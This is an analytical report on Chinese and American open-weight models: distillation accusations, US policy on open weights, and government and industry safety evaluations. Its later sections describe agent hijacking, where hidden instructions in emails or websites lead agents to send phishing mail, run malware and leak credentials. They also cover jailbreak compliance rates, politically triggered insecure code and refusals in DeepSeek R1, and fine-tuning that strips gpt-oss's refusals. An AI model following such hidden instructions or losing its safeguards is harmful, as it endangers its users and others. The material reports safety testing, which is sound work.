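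K3's answers suggest it was trained on output from Claude, though not clearly from Fable. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Colville reports in *Moonshot, Revisited* that Greenblatt traced this to data from an older Claude model. Colville also notes that people openly share collections of Fable's answers on Hugging Face for distillation, so a developer could train on them without using fake accounts.

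Anthropic's September accusation complicates the test, because Greenblatt ran it before the weights were public. If Moonshot was already passing requests to Claude in July, some of the answers that named Claude may have come from Claude. Researchers can rule this out by repeating the test on the published weights, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly explained some of K3's performance but nowhere near all of it, and that the model's size accounted for many of its gains. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an analyst who saw "genuine algorithmic innovations" in the model. A mixed explanation seems to fit the evidence best. Moonshot very probably trained K3 on some of Claude's answers, but the public evidence doesn't establish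 that it used Fable's, and copying alone doesn't explain how good K3 is.

### What copying has to do with origin

Even if Moonshot did everything Kratsios alleged, "theft" may be the wrong word. Experts quoted by Shen pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, and the commentator Kevin Xu, whom Colville cites, says distillation isn't legally intellectual property theft in the United States. Using fake accounts to get around a company's terms is still deceptive.

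Distillation happens in the United States too. Elon Musk testified that his company SpaceXAI had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry. SpaceXAI's methods may differ from Moonshot's. But officials who object to distillation should also object when American companies do it, or they invite the charge of a double standard.

Anthropic argues that it matters who copies a model, because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and a Chinese developer could pass its abilities to the army or the security services. It adds that publishing the weights increases the danger, because the abilities then spread beyond any one government's control. For this risk, unlike censorship or back doors, an open Chinese model is worse than a closed one. However, a distilled model's safeguards can be tested, and a model that refuses dangerous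 requests is no less safe for having learned to refuse them from Claude.

American officials have also described the copies inconsistently. In April, a State Department cable said that distilled models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but lack their full performance. In July, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called Moonshot's alleged copying a "heist" of invaluable property. Both descriptions could be true, but Moonshot would have gained less from copying if the resulting model was weaker than the original.

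The accusation has since spread to more companies. In September, three American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of systematically collecting the output of American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China rejected the charge and threatened to retaliate. That week Anthropic also said Alibaba was among the companies that had distilled Claude. Two months later Alibaba decided to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, which did not address the accusation.

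## Whether Americans treated openness itself as a danger before 2025

Most American complaints about Chinese open models date from 2025 or later. Before that, Americans argued mainly about American models, and about whether anyone should publish the weights of a powerful one. American Action Forum's *AI Leadership Isn’t Won by Hiding the Ball*, a comment on the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, says that in the years before the plan, strict controls on chip exports and "skepticism toward open-source models defined U.S. policy".

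The claim about chips is easy to confirm, since the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The claim about open models is harder to judge, because common scepticism may not become policy, and policies made to address other worries can still burden open models.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam.

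OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped at most to gain time for discussion. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions, a method it called staged release. In May it justified releasing the second version partly on the grounds that many others could already train something similar. This was an argument from marginal risk, made almost five years before Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out their steps for assessing such risk.

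A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. At Cornell University, researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The medium-sized version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next larger one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model, which it did in November. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

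Other developers adopted the practice for a while. Hugging Face and Ai2 held back their larger models, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. No law enforced this norm, and it was fragile. Later that month, two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size copy.

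OpenAI worried about release, and it mentioned malicious actors with political aims but named no country. That worry is hard to call a stigma, because OpenAI said what kind of evidence would change its mind and then did change it. Two signers of the announcement later took different sides. In 2025, Miles Brundage backed the ATOM Project's call for American open models, while Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wants mandatory tests before the release of any highly capable model. Both positions are compatible with the 2019 announcement.

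### Sutskever's remarks in 2023

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder, told The Verge "Flat out, we were wrong" about its original commitment to openness, as quoted by Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

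Few leading American developers have condemned open release so broadly. But in the same interview Sutskever conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The following month he explained his view more fully in a Stanford talk, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He thought that publishing less capable models was "a great thing" because it kept power from concentrating in the companies that build AI. At some level of ability, though, publishing them would become "obviously irresponsible". His example was a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians.

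Sutskever was predicting a future risk. When his interviewer asked whether safety or money had led OpenAI to close its models, he answered that the models of the day weren't capable enough for safety to be the reason. A company that closes its models for other reasons still benefits if the public comes to see closed models as more responsible.

Less than two years later, Sam Altman also said that OpenAI had been wrong, this time for being too closed. Competition seems to have influenced both changes more than any new evidence of harm did. In 2023 OpenAI had a lead to protect, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had reduced it.

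### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights, to approved researchers. Within days someone posted them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Guzman (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak, while most other large developers kept their models closed.

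On 6 June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risks. They said LLaMA had complied with a request to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT had refused. They also cited Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make fake pornography of real women. The senators argued that a company can correct a closed model after such abuse, but an open one "will always be available to bad actors".

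The senators also gave some of the main arguments for openness, writing that outsiders with access to a model can find and fix its flaws and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. But they thought closed models were easier to control "at least at this stage of technology's development". They asked Meta nine questions, including whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable or too large to publish.

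They were plainly bothered by openness, and by what they saw as Meta's carelessness. They listed fraud, spam, malware, harassment and other crimes as harms, and they named no foreign country. Their letter had no legal force, but experts told VentureBeat that it threatened the open-source AI community. Meta still released Llama 2 openly six weeks later, as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*.

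### The protest at Meta's offices

Activists then planned to gather outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September and demand that the company stop publishing weights, according to the announcement in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). They called the practice "irreversible proliferation", a phrase that compares a language model to a nuclear weapon. The organiser, Holly Elmore, contrasted Meta with the other top AI laboratories, which were keeping their weights private.

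The protest went ahead, according to an IEEE Spectrum report reposted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. Of the episodes before 2025, this one comes closest to stigmatizing release itself. The activists distinguished Meta from responsible developers and called its conduct "proliferation," a term borrowed from weapons control. But they also made the factual argument that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety measures.

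They did not start a mass movement. Even some people who shared Elmore's fears about AI doubted that published weights were the right target, because Meta's models trailed the best closed ones and were useful for safety research. Elmore found the danger harder to explain than she had expected and planned to devote her next few protests to a general pause in AI development.

### Biden's order and the NTIA's answer

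President Biden wrote in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, that models with widely available weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" (Federal Register, 2023). For these models he ordered only a public consultation and a report within 270 days.

The mandatory part of the order applied to open and closed models alike. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government about their training, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. Biden therefore singled out open weights for study but put no special duty on their developers. Another section directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These rules would cover foreigners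 of every nationality, and they concerned rented computers, not published weights.

In February 2024, while the Commerce Department's NTIA was gathering comments, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published their paper on marginal risk. They found that most earlier studies of misuse were incomplete, so people who wanted restrictions had not yet established how much harm came from open weights. The paper did not show that open models were safe.

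The NTIA adopted the same test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which explains that considering marginal risk helps avoid rules for open models that are "unduly stricter" than those for other systems posing a similar risk. That comes close to a rule against stigmatising openness. After reading 332 comments, the agency concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions, but that it couldn't rule out future ones.

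The harm the NTIA documented most clearly came from image generators. Open models had made it cheap to produce realistic sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, and the NTIA judged that this increased marginal risk. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models responsible, has only 860 million weights. Biden's order was about models with at least tens of billions, so restricting those larger models would not have addressed this harm.

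The NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models by choosing warning signs for each risk, setting thresholds in advance and considering intervention when a model crossed one. It also recommended measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, because a restriction works best before anyone has released an open model with that ability. The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this.

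The NTIA (2024) announced its report under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", which was warmer than the report itself. The agency had considered actively promoting openness and decided against it, partly because that policy would have left the government less able to understand the risks. Still, the agency would hardly have chosen that headline if it had regarded open weights as disreputable.

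President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as NOTUS notes. DeepSeek released R1 the same day.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener made the most serious attempt at regulation when he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered both open and closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take precautions against critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

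Developers also had to be able to shut their models down, which they cannot do to a copy on someone else's computer. Staff of a California Assembly committee replied that this duty covered only models that the developers themselves controlled, and that the open-source community could "rest easy".

The bill's treatment of modified models was a bigger problem. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that a developer might have to certify that versions fine-tuned by other people would not pose an unreasonable risk. Since Meta can't stop strangers from undoing Llama's safety training, the only way to comply might have been to keep the weights closed. Some of the bill's supporters thought it should keep a dangerous model's weights closed.

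The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, complained that Wiener's bill would penalise companies for opening their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill "troubling". Wiener amended it on 15 August after discussions that included open-source developers, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance", and it made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result.

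The second change relieved Meta of responsibility when another company spent at least $10 million retraining its model. Below that sum, the original developer remained responsible, which left Meta exposed to the most likely kind of misuse, because removing a model's safeguards costs far less. The standard was reasonable care, though, which a careful company could hope to meet. The bill's immediate effect would also have been small, because Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had used less than half as much computing as the bill's threshold.

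SB 1047 burdened open models, but it was not mainly about openness. Companies also did not divide over the bill according to whether their models were open or closed. OpenAI and Anthropic both had closed models, but OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to a threshold based on cost and computing. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The veto spared open models a burden, but this objection wasn't a defence of openness and could even support rules for many smaller models, including open ones.

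### The January 2025 export rule

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the export rule with three tiers of countries that OpenAI later proposed to adapt. The rule controlled exports of chips and, for the first time, model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

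The Commerce Department exempted open weights, reasoning that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being and that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model no more powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when an equivalent is free.

Officials who saw openness itself as a danger would not have given open models the lighter treatment. But that treatment also came partly from American export law, which has long exempted published information. Oddly, the exemption meant that a company might need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but could release them to the whole world, including China, without one.

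The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

### Fear of foreign users and fear of foreign makers

China was already part of the argument in 2024, when the NTIA devoted several pages of a report to what "countries of concern" might do with American weights. The NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. A Chinese company could download one and save the cost of training its own, and an army could run one on its own machines, where the American developer would never see it. The chip controls were meant to make training difficult for China, so free weights partly defeated them.

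The NTIA called the marginal risk to military research unknown. OpenAI had caught hackers linked to foreign governments using ChatGPT, so adversaries evidently used closed models even when open ones were available.

Some members of Congress wanted to act sooner. In May 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to control exports of AI systems, including open ones. It did not become law.

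On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Some of the researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Both replies have some force, but the terms did not stop the researchers, which illustrates how little a licence can do once the weights are public.

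Three days later Meta made an exception to those terms for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The Reuters report probably didn't cause the decision, because arrangements with so many partners take longer than three days. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models won out over Chinese ones.

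The NTIA had made Clegg's point in July, when it wrote that widely used American models would help the United States set global norms, and that developing countries with access to them might use fewer models from countries of concern. It also thought that American weights could steer AI towards democratic values, but said this was "not a given". These are also the main arguments of the Action Plan and OpenAI's policy post, which came a year later. The NTIA made them under an administration that supposedly distrusted open models.

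The American worry about China in 2024 was still different from the one that followed. The NTIA and the critics of Llama feared foreign users of American models. The senators who wrote about DeepSeek in August 2025 feared foreign makers of models that Americans might use. The two fears have nearly opposite consequences for American open weights:

| | Foreign users | Foreign makers |
|---|---|---|
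| Typical example | Chinese military researchers fine-tune Llama | An American company builds a product on DeepSeek's R1 |
| What could go wrong | A rival gains abilities it did not pay for | Hidden flaws, censored answers, dependence |
| Advice to American developers | Keep your best weights closed | Publish good weights, so that people have an alternative |
| Advice to American users | None | Avoid Chinese models, or test and isolate them |

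The record before 2025 is easy to misread because concern about China can look exactly like a stigma on openness. Someone who opposed publishing Llama because the Chinese army might download it disapproved of an American open model but had no complaint about an American closed one.

The change from one fear to the other fits the events of the time. When America had the best open models, China had more to gain from downloading them, and few Americans had reason to use a Chinese one. R1 reversed this within weeks. But Americans distrusted Chinese technology long before R1. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, so Americans may have said little about Chinese models because they hadn't noticed them.

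Hawley's focus shifted quickly from open weights to China. In 2023 he and Blumenthal wrote about open weights without mentioning China. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. The bill did not distinguish between open and closed models.

### How far the disapproval spread

| Date | Event | Target | Effect on open weights |
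|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Openness, pending evidence | Delayed one model by nine months |
| March and April 2023 | Sutskever's remarks | Openness, for very capable future models | None outside OpenAI |
| June 2023 | Senators' letter to Meta | Openness, and Meta's lack of precautions | None |
| September 2023 | Protest at Meta | Openness | None |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, section on open weights | Openness, as a subject for study | A consultation and a report |
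| February 2024 | Kapoor and colleagues' paper | Neither; weak evidence about misuse | Gave the NTIA a test to apply |
| July 2024 | NTIA report | Openness and foreign users, as risks to monitor | Advice against restrictions |
| August and September 2024 | SB 1047 passes, then Newsom vetoes it | Catastrophic harm from any very large model | None, though it would have burdened the largest open models |
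| November 2024 | Report on Llama and the Chinese military | Foreign users | None |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defence work | Neither; promotes American open models against Chinese ones | More official use |
| January 2025 | Export rule | Foreign users of closed weights | Exempted |

Some people did disapprove of openness, including influential ones such as OpenAI's chief scientist and senators from both parties, but nearly all of them attached conditions. They objected only to publishing models that were above some level of ability or had not been properly assessed, or they objected only for the time being. These conditions suggest that they were estimating a risk, even if they estimated it badly. The least conditional objections came from Elmore's protesters, who had the least power.

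Meta was criticized, but it didn't suffer the discrimination and loss of status that would amount to a full stigma. It kept its users and gained the Defense Department as a potential user. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported 20 million downloads of Llama 3 within about four months of its release in April 2024. Google and Microsoft had also published weights, though not those of their most advanced models. In December, according to Hays (2024), the Meta vice president Manohar Paluri called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world in which companies enclosed AI and sold access to intelligence.

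No federal or Californian rule before 2025 prohibited releasing a model's weights. The American Action Forum initially stated that scepticism had defined policy, but later wrote, more accurately, that some policymakers and companies had called for aggressive restrictions on open models and that these efforts had failed.

The lack of a rule doesn't prove there was no stigma, because lobbying and constitutional doubts also made one harder to adopt. Some commenters told the NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. Informal disapproval could also have discouraged releases that nobody ever heard about. But the companies that kept their best models closed had a commercial reason to do so, since they were selling access to them, and Sutskever said competition mattered more than safety in OpenAI's choice to stay closed.

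## Whether Chinese open models are less safe than American ones

The US government has tested several Chinese open models for safety, but it has compared them mostly with American closed models. Because the two groups differ in both nationality and openness, these comparisons can't show which difference is responsible for a gap in safety. A fairer test would compare Chinese open models with American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but few studies have done so.

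A model can be less safe for the person who uses it, for example because it writes code with security holes, or less safe for other people, because it helps its user harm them. The danger to other people depends as much on the model's abilities as on its refusals. A weak model that refuses nothing may be less dangerous to the public than a strong one that refuses many requests, especially after someone has removed the strong one's refusals.

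### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

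CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI's summary pools the American models in all three results, so it gives no separate safety score for gpt-oss. If the 8% jailbreak figure is a plain average that includes gpt-oss, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three models refused everything. On that assumption, an American open model resisted this jailbreak far better than a Chinese one. The same calculation isn't possible for the hijacking result, because CAISI compared DeepSeek with "frontier" American models there and may have left gpt-oss out.

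An earlier jailbreak test included another American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 harmful prompts early in 2025, and SecurityWeek reported that R1 was the only model that failed on every prompt. Llama therefore did better, but the ranking alone doesn't show that it was much safer, because a model that resisted only one prompt would still have ranked above R1 with a 98% failure rate.

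CAISI does list gpt-oss separately in its results for abilities. The figures below are the percentages of tasks each model solved, taken from the table CAISI published in December 2025 with its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test | gpt-oss (American, open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Chinese, open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Chinese, open) | GPT-5 (American, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 |
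| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |

In the two cyber tests, gpt-oss scores about the same as the Chinese open models, and GPT-5 scores much higher than all three. An attacker choosing among open models in late 2025 would have had little reason to prefer one country's models over the other's.

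Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested the models of only one Chinese company. The poor scores were good evidence against DeepSeek's models, not against those of Alibaba or the French company Mistral. Applying them to all foreign AI starts to turn an estimate of risk into a stigma.

### Later Chinese models

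Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers varied by language. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points that CAISI tested, roughly as many as R1-0528's. Its answers in English agreed with 7%, and those in Spanish and Arabic with hardly any. An American company using the model in English would therefore encounter far fewer of these talking points than a Chinese-speaking customer. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

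CAISI's later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no test of political narratives, which fits Representative Khanna's complaint that the agency had stopped publishing such results. The V4 Pro evaluation, from May 2026, covers only abilities and costs and has no safety tests.

The fullest later test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. CAISI also used an automated system that continually generates new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open models tested, though not for as long as the American closed ones.

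Its refusals were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

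All the American models in these safety tests were closed. CAISI tested them as the public gets them, with any filters the developer runs around the model. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as a customer hosting them normally would. A company choosing between Claude and a self-hosted GLM-5.2 needs this comparison. But it doesn't show that Z.ai trains its models less carefully than an American developer of open models does, since a self-hosted gpt-oss wouldn't have had OpenAI's filters either.

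*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out two weeks later and covered only hacking. In one exercise, The Last Ones, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

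K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack. K3 did not reach the most serious level, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in about 20.

American officials could present these results as evidence of an American lead, but a low score is better for public safety. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, so its limited ability was the main protection. The American models scored higher with their filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

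Outside testers have found gaps in Moonshot's safeguards as well. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July and got them to discuss both subjects. Mindgard didn't establish whether the advice would have worked. The report gives no results for an American open model, so it doesn't show that Kimi's safeguards are worse than gpt-oss's.

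### Insecure code under political prompts

Another line of research looked for defects that would hurt an honest user. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested R1 and several other models on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added details about the customer that were irrelevant to the work, such as a location in Tibet or a connection to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. With 121 combinations of details and five repeats, each model received 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code for security. When CrowdStrike checked this grader against a human on 85 answers, it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

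Without the added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare puts the rate for a Western open model in the same study at 16%, so the two were close in ordinary use. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

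CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that careless code was a side effect. It doesn't think DeepSeek set out to sabotage anyone's software. If that's right, the defect comes from Chinese political control but isn't the deliberate back door that Senator Cotton and others warn about. The test prompts leaned towards subjects that are sensitive in China, so they could miss weak spots in an American model.

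The same pattern appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. An American model can evidently acquire the pattern through distillation, and a buyer who checks only where the original weights came from would miss it.

An attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment failed. gersonkroiz explains in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that CrowdStrike's post left out many details of the design, and that the people repeating it had no background in security. In one of their experiments, the grader marked about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political prompt, which left little room for a prompt to make it worse. The tasks may have been too hard, or the grader too strict. gersonkroiz also reports that R1 solved programming tasks normally for a fictional Falun Gong company and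 began to refuse only when the prompt said the company was affiliated with a terrorist group.

CrowdStrike's experiment was much larger, so the failure doesn't refute it. But until someone else reproduces the effect, the experiment is weak support for a general rule against Chinese coding models. A company can also test a model for the effect cheaply by running the company's own tasks with and without the details about the customer.

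### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained a version of the larger model to be harmful in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers had in mind an adversary with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could improve a finished model but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

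They first used a further round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

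| Area | Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on the others | Ahead on one test, level or slightly ahead on the rest |
| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with a browser |
| Cybersecurity | Behind on the hacking puzzles; neither completed a simulated network attack without hints | Not tested |

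The altered gpt-oss was therefore, if anything, slightly more dangerous in biology than the Chinese models. Wallace and colleagues accept that its release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. But they retrained only their own model. An attacker could improve the Chinese models too, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to them.

Two findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The first was that the altered gpt-oss did no better overall than o3, which was already below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was that at least one rival open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

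The company was testing a product it wanted to release. The researchers also list weaknesses in their work. They had fairly little training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Some of the scores were uncertain by several points, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter in a real attack.

Even so, OpenAI did more than some Chinese developers have reported doing. When DeepSeek released v3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. Z.ai likewise reported no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2. Both companies' conduct differed from OpenAI's, but that doesn't show whose weights would be more harmful after retraining.

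### The gap between open and closed models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones at hacking. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

It used 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't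 among the best closed models even at release. The upper end of the estimate therefore describes the best open model and would be too low for V4-Pro.

Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

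AISI sees the delay as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before anyone can download an equivalent without safeguards. The delay may not keep shrinking. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and places Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The British institute describes this as a gap between open and closed models. CAISI, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind across a wider range of abilities, describes a gap between China and the United States. Both compared Chinese open models with American closed ones, so their figures can't show whether openness or nationality explains the lag. Tests of Amazon's open Ergo and Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max would help, but both models are only weeks old.

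### What retraining removes

Of the safety differences between models, refusals are the easiest to remove. The gap between R1-0528's 94% compliance rate and the American models' 8% matters when an attacker only types prompts, but someone willing to retrain gpt-oss can make it as compliant as R1. For this reason, CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

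In hijacking, by contrast, the attacker sends a message to someone else's agent and has no access to the model's weights. The agent's owner could retrain the model to resist, but most owners will run it largely unchanged. R1-0528's weakness to hijacking was therefore a good reason for a company not to build agents on it. The weakness is also specific to that model, since GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack nine months later.

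Political slant and insecure code also mostly affect honest users, and few of them will look for a defect that appears only when a prompt mentions Tibet.

Knowledge a model never learned is the hardest thing for an attacker to restore. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out the 8–9% of the training data related to biological threats. The resulting models resisted later training on up to 25,000 papers about those subjects and did just as well on ordinary tasks.

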